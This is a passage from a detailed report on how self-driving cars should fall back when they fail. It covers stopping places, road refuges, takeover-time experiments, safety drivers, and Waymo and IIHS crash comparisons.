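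Kröger and Brettin conclude from this that a car perhaps shouldn't drive on a stretch of road, even one it handles well, if stopping there would leave it in an unacceptable position that nobody could fix remotely. A long tunnel without a shoulder would be an obvious candidate. The developer would in effect be choosing the fallback when deciding where the car may drive, before any failure.

Someone still has to set the limit on acceptable risk. *Risk Management Core* (2023) treats comparing the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion as a separate step and notes that several criteria may apply at once. For example, a fleet could meet a limit on deaths but fail one on minor injuries. Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues constrain the vehicle's planner with requirements on the rates of accidents, injuries and fatalities as the situation changes. In their simulation, a pedestrian jaywalks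 in front of the car while another vehicle is behind it, so the model has to account for the risk of a rear-end crash if the car brakes hard.

Crashes involving stopped cars are rare, which makes the risk slow to measure directly. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) splits the rate of a hazardous behavior into two factors:

expected rate = frequency of the trigger × probability of the hazardous behavior, given the trigger

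Testers can estimate the rate of a frequent event from much less driving than that of a rare one. For fallback, a company could count stops across its fleet, study separately how often a stopped car gets hit, and multiply the two. This works only if both sets of data describe the same conditions, and the paper warns that neglecting dependencies may invalidate the result. For example, stop counts and collision rates from dry weekdays would poorly predict collisions in a snowstorm.

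### Options between normal driving and a dead stop

A damaged car often has better choices than stopping where it is. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium distinguished cars that can finish the trip, perhaps more slowly or only on certain roads, from cars that can at least leave the lane and park. Stopping in the lane is usually the least desirable option, but it is sometimes the best or only one. For example, a car on reserve power in stop-and-go traffic may run out before it reaches the side of the road, and an insect swarm can blind several sensors at once.

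The consortium wanted every car to be able to make a controlled stop throughout the fallback, so that it would not be left coasting if an attempt to park failed. A car built for 120 km/h should always keep enough reserve power to brake to a standstill from that speed. Once stopped, it should stay in place without power.

Engineers can also define in advance what a car may still do after losing some capability. Kröger and Brettin describe proposals for restricted operational design domains, in which the car continues under narrower conditions. Philip Koopman and colleagues suggested "micro" versions of these domains for unusual circumstances, such as driving more slowly in freezing weather. Gyllenhammar and colleagues argue for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, because a single stopping rule can't suit every kind of damage.

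The invented figures illustrate when driving on is safer than stopping on the shoulder. Suppose a car on the freeway has lost a sensor and adds 0.002 of risk for each minute it keeps moving. A side street is three minutes away. The drive there adds 0.006 and stopping there adds 0.004, for a total of 0.01, which is half the risk of stopping on the shoulder. If the drive would take more than eight minutes, the shoulder is safer. The 0.002 is probably the hardest number in the comparison to estimate, because cars seldom drive in a damaged state and each fault leaves them with different abilities.

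The choice depends partly on the type of road. On a highway, Kröger and Brettin see a strong reason to move a car out of a live lane, but trying to do so can make things worse if the fault makes the car swerve into the faster lane. On urban and rural roads, the speed difference is smaller and other drivers are more used to stationary cars, so moving the car is less urgent.

They also worked through five causes of a stop in brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, asking yes-or-no questions until each chain of events reached an end. In most cases the car could begin the maneuver safely and come to a stop. In some, it would have kept driving and broken traffic rules or exceeded its own design limits. The exercise produced no probabilities, but it identified the possibility that the car might neither stop nor hand over, which a comparison of those two options would miss.

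Even the order of stopping places is open to argument. *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles* (García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues) reports a ranking from a British standards project. From least to most risky, it lists designated parking areas, lay-bys, hard shoulders, soft shoulders, side roads, bus or cycle lanes, and stops that block a traffic lane completely. It treats side roads as riskier than hard shoulders, whereas the invented table does the reverse. The project also adjusts each class for local geometry, weather, traffic, passengers and cargo. A planner that used only the ranking would sometimes choose badly, because a quiet residential street could still be safer than the edge of a busy freeway.

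International texts leave developers considerable freedom in how a car stops after a failure. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) classifies minimal risk maneuvers and gives basic principles for choosing among them, but this first part of the standard covers only stops straight ahead or within the lane. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes proposed United Nations guidance that the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, but the underlying requirements do not prescribe where it stops or how it gets there.

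### Refuges built into roads

Highway engineers can improve the stopping places. García and colleagues compare the hard shoulder with two kinds of refuge. An emergency refuge lane is a row of parallel parking slots on the far side of the shoulder, which leaves the shoulder free as a buffer. A safe harbor is a small parking lot inside an interchange, normally behind a barrier. Of the three, the shoulder is the riskiest and the easiest to reach, while the safe harbor is the least risky and the hardest to reach.

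The slot sizes come from a test in which the owners of three ordinary cars drove along a lane as narrow as a shoulder and pulled in ahead of a parked car. Each owner did this ten times at 10, 20 and 30 km/h. The average slot needed ranged from 9.8 m for the shortest car at the lowest speed to 12.9 m for the longest at the highest, and the paper recommends at least 13 m. These were working cars with human drivers, so a car with failed sensors may need a longer slot.

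The capacity of a safe harbor depends mainly on the distance between the exit ramp and the next entrance ramp. With tight ramps, the paper's formula gives 12 stalls at 125 m, 30 at 150 m and 100 at 250 m. With gentle ramps, it gives none at 150 m. Many design standards forbid access points along ramps, so building some of these layouts would require changing the rules.

A road authority has to weigh the danger of stopping beside traffic against the danger of a damaged car driving further to a safer place. In the invented example, if a refuge is as safe as the side street, driving to it is safer than stopping beside traffic as long as the trip takes less than eight minutes, or 4 km at 30 km/h. If the damaged car were twice as dangerous per minute, the limit would drop to 2 km. The useful spacing of refuges therefore depends on how safely cars drive when something is broken, and nobody has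 good figures for that.

Severe weather is the difficult case. García and colleagues expect cars caught outside their design conditions to move onto the shoulder and drive slowly along it until they find a free slot. Seven slots take up 91 m, not counting the tapers at each end. A storm could fill them quickly, and García and colleagues acknowledge that the actual need for space is unknown.

### When one cause stops many cars

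The 20-minute stop in the example assumes that a recovery crew is available and that the stopping place is empty. That is reasonable when cars fail independently. In a fleet of 100 cars, each of which stops once in 1,000 hours for 20 minutes, a given car has a 1 in 3,000 chance of being stopped at any moment. If the stops were independent, the chance that ten or more cars were stopped at once would be less than one in a billion billion.

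In 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped together in the travel lanes of San Francisco's North Beach, according to a court case that Tandon and colleagues cite. They also list a storm in Austin during which several vehicles pulled over and partly blocked traffic. Kröger and Brettin compiled nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk maneuver, and many of them can affect a whole neighborhood at once, including a lost radio connection, an attack on the traffic management system, flash ice and flooding. A software error could affect a wider area, because every car running the same version has it.

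Suppose ten cars stop on freeway shoulders at the same time and one crew clears a car every 20 minutes. The last car waits 200 minutes and the average wait is 110. The average cost of a stop rises from 0.02 to 0.004 + 0.0008 × 110 = 0.092, which is three times the cost of the handover. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that every car fits on the shoulder, and Kröger and Brettin note that a fleet may not have enough space there. Cars that arrive late may have to stop in the lane, where they hold up traffic and perhaps the recovery crew. Because one event can make stops more frequent, leave cars in worse positions and lengthen the wait, multiplying separate averages for these would badly understate the risk.

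More backup equipment helps only if it fails for different reasons than the equipment already there. Kröger and Brettin take this point from nuclear power, where adding more components of the same kind has not been enough to make the failure of a vital safety system extremely unlikely. Plants also need variety, such as emergency diesel generators of different designs. For a robotaxi, a second data connection through the same cell towers would do little good in a blackout.

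If every car has its own driver, no car has to wait for help when several fail at once, because ten people can take over ten cars as quickly as one person can take over one. The drivers' failures may still be linked, since the same fog can hide the road from all of them and a badly designed alert can confuse them all.

### The best case for each arrangement

The case for a safety driver rests on errors that the software doesn't recognize. The Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation center, lists three situations in which a safety driver should step in: conditions outside the operational design domain, system failures, and incorrect actions by the automated driving system. Automatic stopping can deal with the first two, but if the software mispredicts a cyclist's path and doesn't detect the error, nothing triggers a stop. The benefit of a safety driver therefore depends on how many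 dangerous errors per mile the software fails to detect, and what share of them the driver catches in time. If these errors become rare enough, the driver's own mistakes may cause more harm than the driver prevents.

A fallback-ready user makes most sense on a freeway, where stopping is dangerous and the system can often predict when it will reach the end of its domain. Handing over also lets the owner finish the trip. This arrangement depends on how often users fail to take over within the warning time the car actually gives, measured with people who have been looking away from the road for a while. A 3% failure rate may be tolerable if the car can still stop by itself afterward, but much too high if it can't.

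Automatic stopping works best in slow city traffic with many places to pull over and a crew nearby. Unlike a handover to the owner, it also works when the person in the car is asleep, drunk or otherwise unable to drive. The key figure is minutes stopped per thousand miles, broken down by type of place, because in a raw count a stop at a quiet curb weighs the same as one in a live lane. The breakdown should include the worst days, when many cars stop at once.

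Driving on makes sense when the fault is minor and there is a safe place to stop nearby. To justify it, a developer would need to know the crash risk per minute of driving with each kind of fault. Fleet records will contain few examples of each, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulation and from tests in which engineers deliberately disable parts of the car.

The most useful number for choosing between a handover and a stop on a particular road is the ratio of automatic stops to takeovers that were really necessary. In the invented example, stopping in the side street becomes the worse choice once that ratio passes 7.5. A company could estimate the ratio before removing its safety drivers by running the cautious software in the background and noting each time it would have stopped but the driver drove on. Pek and Althoff's check on recorded driving found a similar ratio of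 a little over two interventions for each justified one on its worst trip. Its false alarms were brief, though, and one that ends the trip is considerably worse.

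## Experiments on people taking back control

The choice between handing over control and stopping automatically depends on how often people fail to take over. The 3% failure rate in the earlier example was invented, but researchers have studied takeovers in experiments since about 2000. Most of these experiments use driving simulators, where nobody gets hurt if the person fails.

### A typical experiment

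In these experiments, a volunteer sits in a mock-up of a car, or in a seat with a wheel, pedals and screens. Simulated automation drives along a highway while the volunteer does something else, such as reading, watching a video or typing on a phone. Then an alarm sounds, and the volunteer has to take over. At that moment the car is a fixed number of seconds from a hazard, often a crashed vehicle in its lane. Researchers call this interval the time budget.

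Takeover time runs from the alarm to the volunteer's first deliberate action. Researchers commonly count an action as deliberate if it turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal past 10% of its travel. They also measure how well the volunteer drives afterward, because a driver can grab the wheel promptly and then swerve into another car. Typical measures are the maximum acceleration, the drift within the lane, and the minimum time to collision. Time to collision is how many seconds the car would take to crash if nobody changed speed or direction, and the minimum is the lowest value it reaches.

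Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, tested 30 licensed drivers in Norway. The simulated car traveled at 110 km/h while the drivers kept their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. Each person drove three times, taking over once with the pedals, once with a button and once by steering. On the last drive, two crashed vehicles blocked the lane around a curve, and the alarm came five seconds before the car would reach them.

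Takeovers were generally fastest and safest with the pedals, especially in the emergency. They were slowest with the button, which also led to the closest calls, presumably because pressing it doesn't slow the car as braking does. Only ten drivers used each method in the emergency, so the ranking is tentative.

### How long people take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) contains the largest collection of takeover times, from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in total. The experiments produced 520 mean takeover times, one for each group and condition. These averaged 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from a study in which a 60-second countdown gave people little reason to hurry.

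Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which isolates the effect of changing one thing:

| Change | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 s slower |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | 0.29 s slower |
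| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Audible alert instead of a purely visual one | 1.41 s faster |

The results for closed eyes and audible alerts each rest on five or fewer studies.

Drivers take longer to take back control when they have a larger time budget. Across all the studies, the average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, such as those with 8 seconds or less before a collision, and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can act from how fast they want to. Drivers with seconds to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they touch the controls, so a long takeover time is not a bad sign in itself.

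A handheld phone delays a takeover much more than a video on a mounted screen, because the driver has to put the phone down and move an arm to the wheel. In related work, Zhang found that this movement takes longer than noticing and understanding the alarm. Zhang and colleagues recommend forbidding handheld devices wherever a takeover could be urgent.

Published averages probably make ordinary owners look faster than they are, because people take back control more quickly with practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. An owner whose car asks for help once every few months is closer to a first-time participant, who takes about a second longer. Age had no consistent effect, even when studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

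### How much warning is enough

Drivers do not use all the extra time they are given to take over. In a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, raising the time budget from 3 to 15 seconds lengthened the mean takeover time only from 2.07 to 3.08 seconds, as reported in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026). The remaining seconds are useful because the driver still has to understand the scene and complete a maneuver after touching the controls.

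Researchers most often give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over, but Liang and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that this is too short for many people. Researchers' recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. From these, Liang and colleagues calculate a margin of about 6 seconds on top of a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The total is a little under the 10-second minimum in some Level 3 rules.

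At 110 km/h, a car covers about 260 m in that time. It can give that much notice of a freeway exit on its map, but it may not be able to detect a stopped truck that far ahead, and it can give no notice when a sensor breaks without warning. More notice isn't always better, because drivers may mistake an alarm for a false one if it comes long before any visible problem. Liang and colleagues therefore want the car to predict how long its particular driver will need and add a margin, though they acknowledge that the right margin is still uncertain.

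Some cars on the road give drivers far less warning than laboratory experiments do. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* describes real-car tests near the limits of two vehicles' steering systems. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports that one car alerted its driver an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Even the fastest group in Zhang and colleagues' collection needed more time than that. A driver who relied on the alarm would almost certainly react too late, so only someone already watching the lane could have helped.

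### Why the slowest drivers matter most

The mean takeover time doesn't show how many drivers respond too late. Suppose that 97 drivers out of 100 take over after 2.5 seconds and the other three take 10 seconds. The mean is 2.73 seconds, almost exactly the average in Zhang and colleagues' collection. But if the hazard is 7 seconds away, three drivers hit it, the same 3% failure rate as in the earlier example.

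The more useful quantity is the survival function, which Karimi and colleagues use in their analysis:

S(t) = probability that the driver has not taken over by time t

If drivers have 7 seconds to take over, S(7) is the share who have not responded by then, which is 3% in the example. Halving the other drivers' takeover times would not change this share.

Most takeover times cluster together, with a long tail of slow ones. Zhang and colleagues found that groups with a longer mean takeover time also tended to have a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82, so the mean gives some indication of the tail. They still warn against using the mean to estimate crash risk, because a crash may come from an extreme case, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. In a 2020 lecture, Martens and Zhang (*Transition from automated to manual driving*) likewise described collisions as outliers in the distribution.

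Average takeover times can also hide the worst failures, because a participant who never reacts has no takeover time and is left out of the mean. If the three slow drivers in the example had not reacted at all, the mean would have fallen to 2.5 seconds and the group would have looked faster.

### Quick takeovers can be bad ones

*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, a more recent analysis of 51 studies by Sekadakis and Yannis, found that shorter takeover times went with harder braking and steering, less stable lane keeping and a moderate increase in crashes. Short takeover times usually occur in emergencies, when even a good driver has to brake or swerve hard, so reacting quickly probably did not cause most of this. Still, a developer can't treat a shorter average takeover time as proof of a safer handover.

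The two analyses disagree about urgency and traffic. Sekadakis and Yannis found that takeover times were 36.7% longer with urgent requests and shorter in heavier traffic, while Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. The researchers may have classified urgency differently, since an alarm can sound urgent when the situation isn't. Both analyses found that drivers take over faster when they get an alert and more slowly when they have more time. I would give these shared results more weight than either estimate of the effect of traffic.

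### Watching the hazard and still hitting it

All of this assumes that the driver gets an alarm, but a Level 2 driver or a safety driver may not get one. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments on this situation, with 106 drivers. The main result comes from 76 of them, and *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes their drives in detail.

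Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo that appeared to drive itself behind another car at up to 70 km/h, while a safety driver in the back seat actually controlled it. The researchers had explained that the system could not handle some things, including objects in the lane, and that the participant had to watch the road and step in. Sixty participants received this explanation in classroom training and 16 in writing. Anyone who looked away too long or too often received a reminder.

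After 30 minutes, the Volvo came over a crest and an object, either a garbage bag or an inflatable dummy of a parked car, became visible in the lane about 11 seconds ahead. The car in front soon hid it again, then swerved out of the lane when the Volvo was about 3 seconds from the object. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Because the sample is small, the true rate under these conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%. Even 19% would be alarming for people who had just been trained to intervene.

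Thirty of the drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a reminder after 5 seconds without contact, but they crashed about as often as the others. Holding the wheel saves the time it takes to reach for it, but these drivers were slow to realize that they needed to steer. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterward that they had expected the car to act, an expectation that a sensor in the steering wheel can't detect.

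Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. They gave these ratings after the event, so some may have been explaining their crash to themselves. However, evidence from before the crash is consistent with their ratings. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis of where the drivers had looked during the previous half hour, which linked crashing to looking at the road ahead too little, staring fixedly at its center, and responding slowly to reminders. A simple camera system might score the fixed stare as perfect attention.

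The test track may have made participants too relaxed, since they could assume that the staff in the back seat would keep them safe. But they had seen only 30 minutes of flawless driving, while an owner may see months of it.

### Why reliable automation weakens its supervisor

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch for failures and deal with them. The operator gets little practice but has to take over when something unusual has happened and the job is harder than normal. As the automation improves, the operator gets even less practice and has less reason to pay attention.

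People are also poor at watching for rare events. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* explains that drivers lose vigilance even when they supervise automation for short periods. An employer can forbid drivers from picking up a phone, as some do, but no rule can stop others' minds from wandering while their eyes are on the road.

An invented example shows how a less attentive driver can offset better software. Suppose the software makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and an alert driver catches 95% of them. In a million miles, the driver misses 50 errors. The developer then improves the software to one error every 3,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches only 80%. The driver now misses 67 errors, so the car is more dangerous even though its software makes a third as many. If the software improves to one error every 100,000 miles and the driver catches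 70%, the driver misses only 3 errors per million miles and prevents 7, compared with 950 at the start.

The irony therefore means that supervised cars can go through a dangerous middle stage, when the software works well enough that drivers trust it but still fails too often to justify that trust. It does not mean that better software always makes a supervised car less safe.

### Google's highway trial

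Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, had this problem with its employees. According to the company's 2015 account, it lent self-driving Lexus cars in 2012 to volunteers from outside the project for the freeway part of their commute. The volunteers promised in writing to pay attention the whole time and knew cameras were recording them.

Google's volunteers liked the cars and found their commutes less tiring, but within weeks they were paying less attention than they had promised. At 65 mph, one turned around to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. Google concluded that people quickly trust the technology once they see it work and then struggle to switch back to driving. It decided to develop cars that would never need the passenger to take over.

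Google published an account of the trial rather than a study, with no count of lapses and no comparison group, and it had a commercial interest in defending its strategy. Still, the volunteers had more reason than most customers to behave well, and their lapses developed over weeks of ordinary use, which short experiments miss. The trial also showed a conflict between the passenger's comfort and role as a fallback, because the cars made the commute pleasant by giving people less to do.

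### Trained safety drivers

Unlike these volunteers, safety drivers may lose their jobs if they use a phone at the wheel. They also know the software's weaknesses and may take over many times a day. These differences don't guarantee attention. The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash was watching television on her phone, according to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*.

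The takeover experiments provide little direct evidence about professionals. Zhang and colleagues recorded 18 features of each study, but not professional training. In 486 of their 520 results the car issued a takeover request, whereas a safety driver often has to act without one. The analysis also left out drowsiness and the length of the automated drive, because many papers did not report them, so it can't show how long a shift should be.

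Records from real cars look more encouraging. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis by Favarò and colleagues of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, in which the mean takeover time was about 1.14 seconds. They attribute the gap between this and the 2.72 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' collection to the difference between real cars and simulators. Training and attention seem at least as likely an explanation, because manufacturers' takeovers at that time came largely from road tests, where the drivers were probably trained employees who were already watching the road. The mean also leaves out any driver who never noticed a problem and so never took over.

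Companies use four main safeguards, and the experiments on ordinary drivers give some idea of what each might achieve:

- **Training.** Classroom lessons did not prevent the crashes in Victor and colleagues' experiments. Practice looks more promising, since people take over about a second faster the second time. As the software improves, though, real takeovers become rarer, and a company may have to stage faults on a closed track to keep its drivers in practice.
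- **Gaze monitoring.** Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road in the same experiments, but more than a quarter still crashed. A company could get more out of the cameras by looking for the habits that came before those crashes, such as slow responses to reminders, and taking a driver off the road early.
- **Shorter shifts.** Victor and colleagues' drivers crashed after only half an hour. That suggests frequent breaks, but it doesn't show how performance changes over the following hours, or how quickly a break restores it.
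- **Two-person crews.** A second employee can handle notes and screens, and can speak up when the driver's attention drifts. If each person independently missed 28% of hazards, both would miss only about 8%. But two people who have watched the same car drive well all morning are likely to share the same misplaced trust, and the second one usually has no brake pedal.

### When the car stops by itself

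Honda's Traffic Jam Pilot, a Level 3 system sold in Japan, has to stop the car itself if the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request. A driver who was reading a book may then notice the car braking without knowing why.

In *What Just Happened?*, Cortez, Large and Burnett (2021) used a simulator to explore how drivers behave during an automatic stop. They point out that the maneuver may take drivers completely by surprise, and that it is unclear whether drivers would try to intervene even if the car blocked the controls.

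*Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) found that drivers do intervene, mainly because they would have chosen a different maneuver, such as steering around an obstacle when the car is stopping behind it. This conclusion came from four studies: a video survey of preferred maneuvers, a comparison of allowing and blocking interventions, a test of a display that projected advice into the driver's view of the road, and a study of the stop from the position of other drivers nearby.

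An owner who wakes up halfway through a safe stop may swerve into the next lane. Blocking the steering wheel would prevent a crash when the car detects a vehicle there that the driver can't see, but it would be a mistake when the car is stopping because its sensors have failed, since perhaps only the driver can see the lane.

Karakaya found that the risk of collision can fall when, for example, the car's advice to the driver accounts for traffic in neighboring lanes. A developer could go further and design the car to always let the driver brake but resist steering toward a lane that working sensors show is occupied. The driver also needs to know what the car is about to do, because a driver who knows it is heading for the shoulder has less reason to grab the wheel.

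### What simulators cannot show

Nearly all the experiments in Zhang and colleagues' collection used simulators, and only five used a real car. Participants can't get hurt by failing in a simulator, so they may feel less urge to react quickly. Zhang and colleagues therefore trust the direction of the effects more than their exact size in seconds. Holding a phone very probably delays people's reactions on real roads too, but perhaps not by 1.33 seconds.

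The loss of steering skill is also hard to reproduce in a simulator. In normal driving, the eyes continually guide the hands, and *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that automation interrupts this link. In one experiment it describes, drivers who took over from automatic steering drifted further sideways and came closer to a collision. A simulator without motion or realistic steering forces may make the first seconds of control harder or easier than they would be in a car.

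A more basic difficulty is that measuring rare failures takes many drivers. If all 30 participants in an experiment take over in time, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. Ruling out a rate above 3% with the usual 95% confidence takes about 100 drivers with no failures, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000. Each driver can be truly surprised only once, because drivers already take over faster the second time. Zhang and colleagues' whole collection, built up over 18 years, has 4,556 participants across hundreds of conditions.

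Simulators also can't reproduce months of uneventful driving. A participant who has known the system for half an hour expects something to happen because they know they are in an experiment. An owner using the system for the two-hundredth trip home no longer expects a problem, and may be tired or have had a drink.

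## Fleet records with and without a person on board

Test fleets, with trained employees at the wheel, cover the long, uneventful miles that a simulator can't reproduce. Companies have most often reported the number of disengagements, which doesn't measure how often a car needs its safety driver or how often the driver misses a problem. In principle, the fleets' records could show both.

### Why disengagement counts mislead

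For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their automated miles and disengagements annually. The definition of a disengagement in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) required someone at the company to judge whether a takeover had been necessary for safety. A driver told to take over at the slightest doubt will produce more disengagements than one told to wait, even though the first is probably the safer driver. A company can also lower its count by testing on easy streets.

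The annual totals count every event equally, so a shutdown followed by a crash counts the same as a takeover from a car that was slow to merge. In October 2021, a test vehicle belonging to the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its software shutting down. The software had treated a tiny rounding difference as an error in the car's location.

The reports also covered only vehicles with testing permits, so they excluded commercial trips. California stopped requiring these reports in April 2026 and now asks companies to report other events, including system failures and immobilizations.

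The word "disengagement" has no fixed meaning. Waymo's researchers use it for any switch out of automated mode, whether or not safety was the reason. Their figures for 2019 imply at least 27,000 disengagements in 6.1 million miles, an average of at least one every 226 miles. Fewer than one in a thousand prevented a collision, counting even minor contact.

### What would have happened without the driver

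That last figure comes from *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* by Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), who all worked for Waymo. They asked what each car would have done if its safety driver had not intervened. They examined 6.1 million supervised miles around Phoenix in 2019, plus 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and 2020.

For each disengagement, the researchers gave the software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from just before the driver took over. They used the software version running that day, since later versions had learned from these same events. The simulation then produced the path the car would have taken over the next few seconds. If that path overlapped with another road user's recorded path, the researchers checked whether the other person would have reacted. For example, a driver behind the car had no reason to brake in real life if the safety driver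 kept the car moving, but would have braked if the software had slowed down. The researchers used a model of human reactions to add this braking or swerving, and counted a contact only if the two still collided.

They found 47 contacts in all, including very minor ones:

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning paths | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
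| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching a stopped car | 1 | 2 |

Two of the simulated contacts also happened in reality, but were less severe because the driver intervened. The drivers therefore prevented 27 of the 46 contacts that would have occurred on supervised trips, or 59%. Five of the eight most serious contacts, those severe enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles, were simulated.

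Safety drivers seem to have helped most with traffic from the front and sides. In four of the simulated crashes, another driver tried to pass on the right while the Waymo was slowing for a right turn with its signal on. The safety driver took over each time; otherwise, the software would have turned into the passing car. Safety drivers could do much less about traffic approaching from behind, which was involved in most of the actual contacts.

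The prevented contacts were also rare, at one per 226,000 miles. A safety driver who covered 100 miles a day, 250 days a year, would prevent one about every nine years, and would have to stay ready the whole time.

This is the most direct published estimate of what a safety driver adds, because it compares the same car in the same situation with and without one. But outsiders can't rerun it, since the model of human reactions belongs to Waymo. The model also gives only one response to each situation, although one real driver might brake in time while another is looking at the radio. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive. The simulations also describe software that is now seven years old.

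### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo's own staff also produce the largest comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. The latest update, which Waymo announced in September 2026, covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver on board through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, which is 82% fewer. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent, and crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% less frequent. The rates imply that Waymo's vehicles had about 182 injury crashes and 3 crashes with a serious injury or death. If the human benchmark were exact, the 95% confidence interval would be about 79% to 85% for the reduction in injury crashes and 85% to 99% for the reduction in crashes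 with a serious injury or death.

The reductions differ greatly by type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |

The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark used for them. Waymo starts from police records in the counties where it operates, excludes freeway crashes, and weights the rest toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because it assumes people don't report 32% of injury crashes. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Peer-reviewed journals have published papers on the method, and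 researchers can download the crash list and mileage to check the results.

The comparison also leaves out freeways, where a stopped car is in the most danger. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has since barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several incidents there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. In one, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters caused no collisions or injuries, so a crash comparison would not have counted them even if it had included freeways.

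### What independent researchers found

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, took the opposite approach to the reporting problem. They left the human crash figures unchanged and removed minor incidents from the automated ones. They read the written account of every crash that companies had reported to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), from July 2021 to December 2024. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known brand. They answered yes or maybe for only 22% of 736 crashes.

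Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the data covered few miles, the driverless and human rates were about the same. Crashes with a nonfatal injury were 81% less frequent for the driverless cars.

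This closely matches Waymo's own 82% for injury crashes, though the underlying rates differ widely. IIHS puts human drivers at 1.49 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars at 0.28, while Waymo reports 3.77 and 0.67. Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human side and IIHS removes minor ones from the automated side, which makes both IIHS rates lower. The periods and areas also differ. Because two such different methods give nearly the same ratio, Waymo's choice of benchmark is less likely to have produced the result.

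Neither benchmark is ideal. In the IIHS comparison, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and no mileage data exist to correct for this. Both benchmarks also include drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that beats them could still be worse than a sober, attentive person. Teoh and colleagues say that a crash rate below that of human drivers doesn't by itself make a fleet safe.

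Empty cars complicate the injury figures because they have no occupants to injure, and about half of the Waymo vehicles in the IIHS crashes were empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 28% of the more serious crashes involving driverless cars injured somebody, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The share rose to 44% when Jang counted only driverless cars with people inside, so Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbag figures show a similar reduction, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. That is a good answer for the overall result, but a passenger deciding whether to get in would still want an injury rate for occupied cars.

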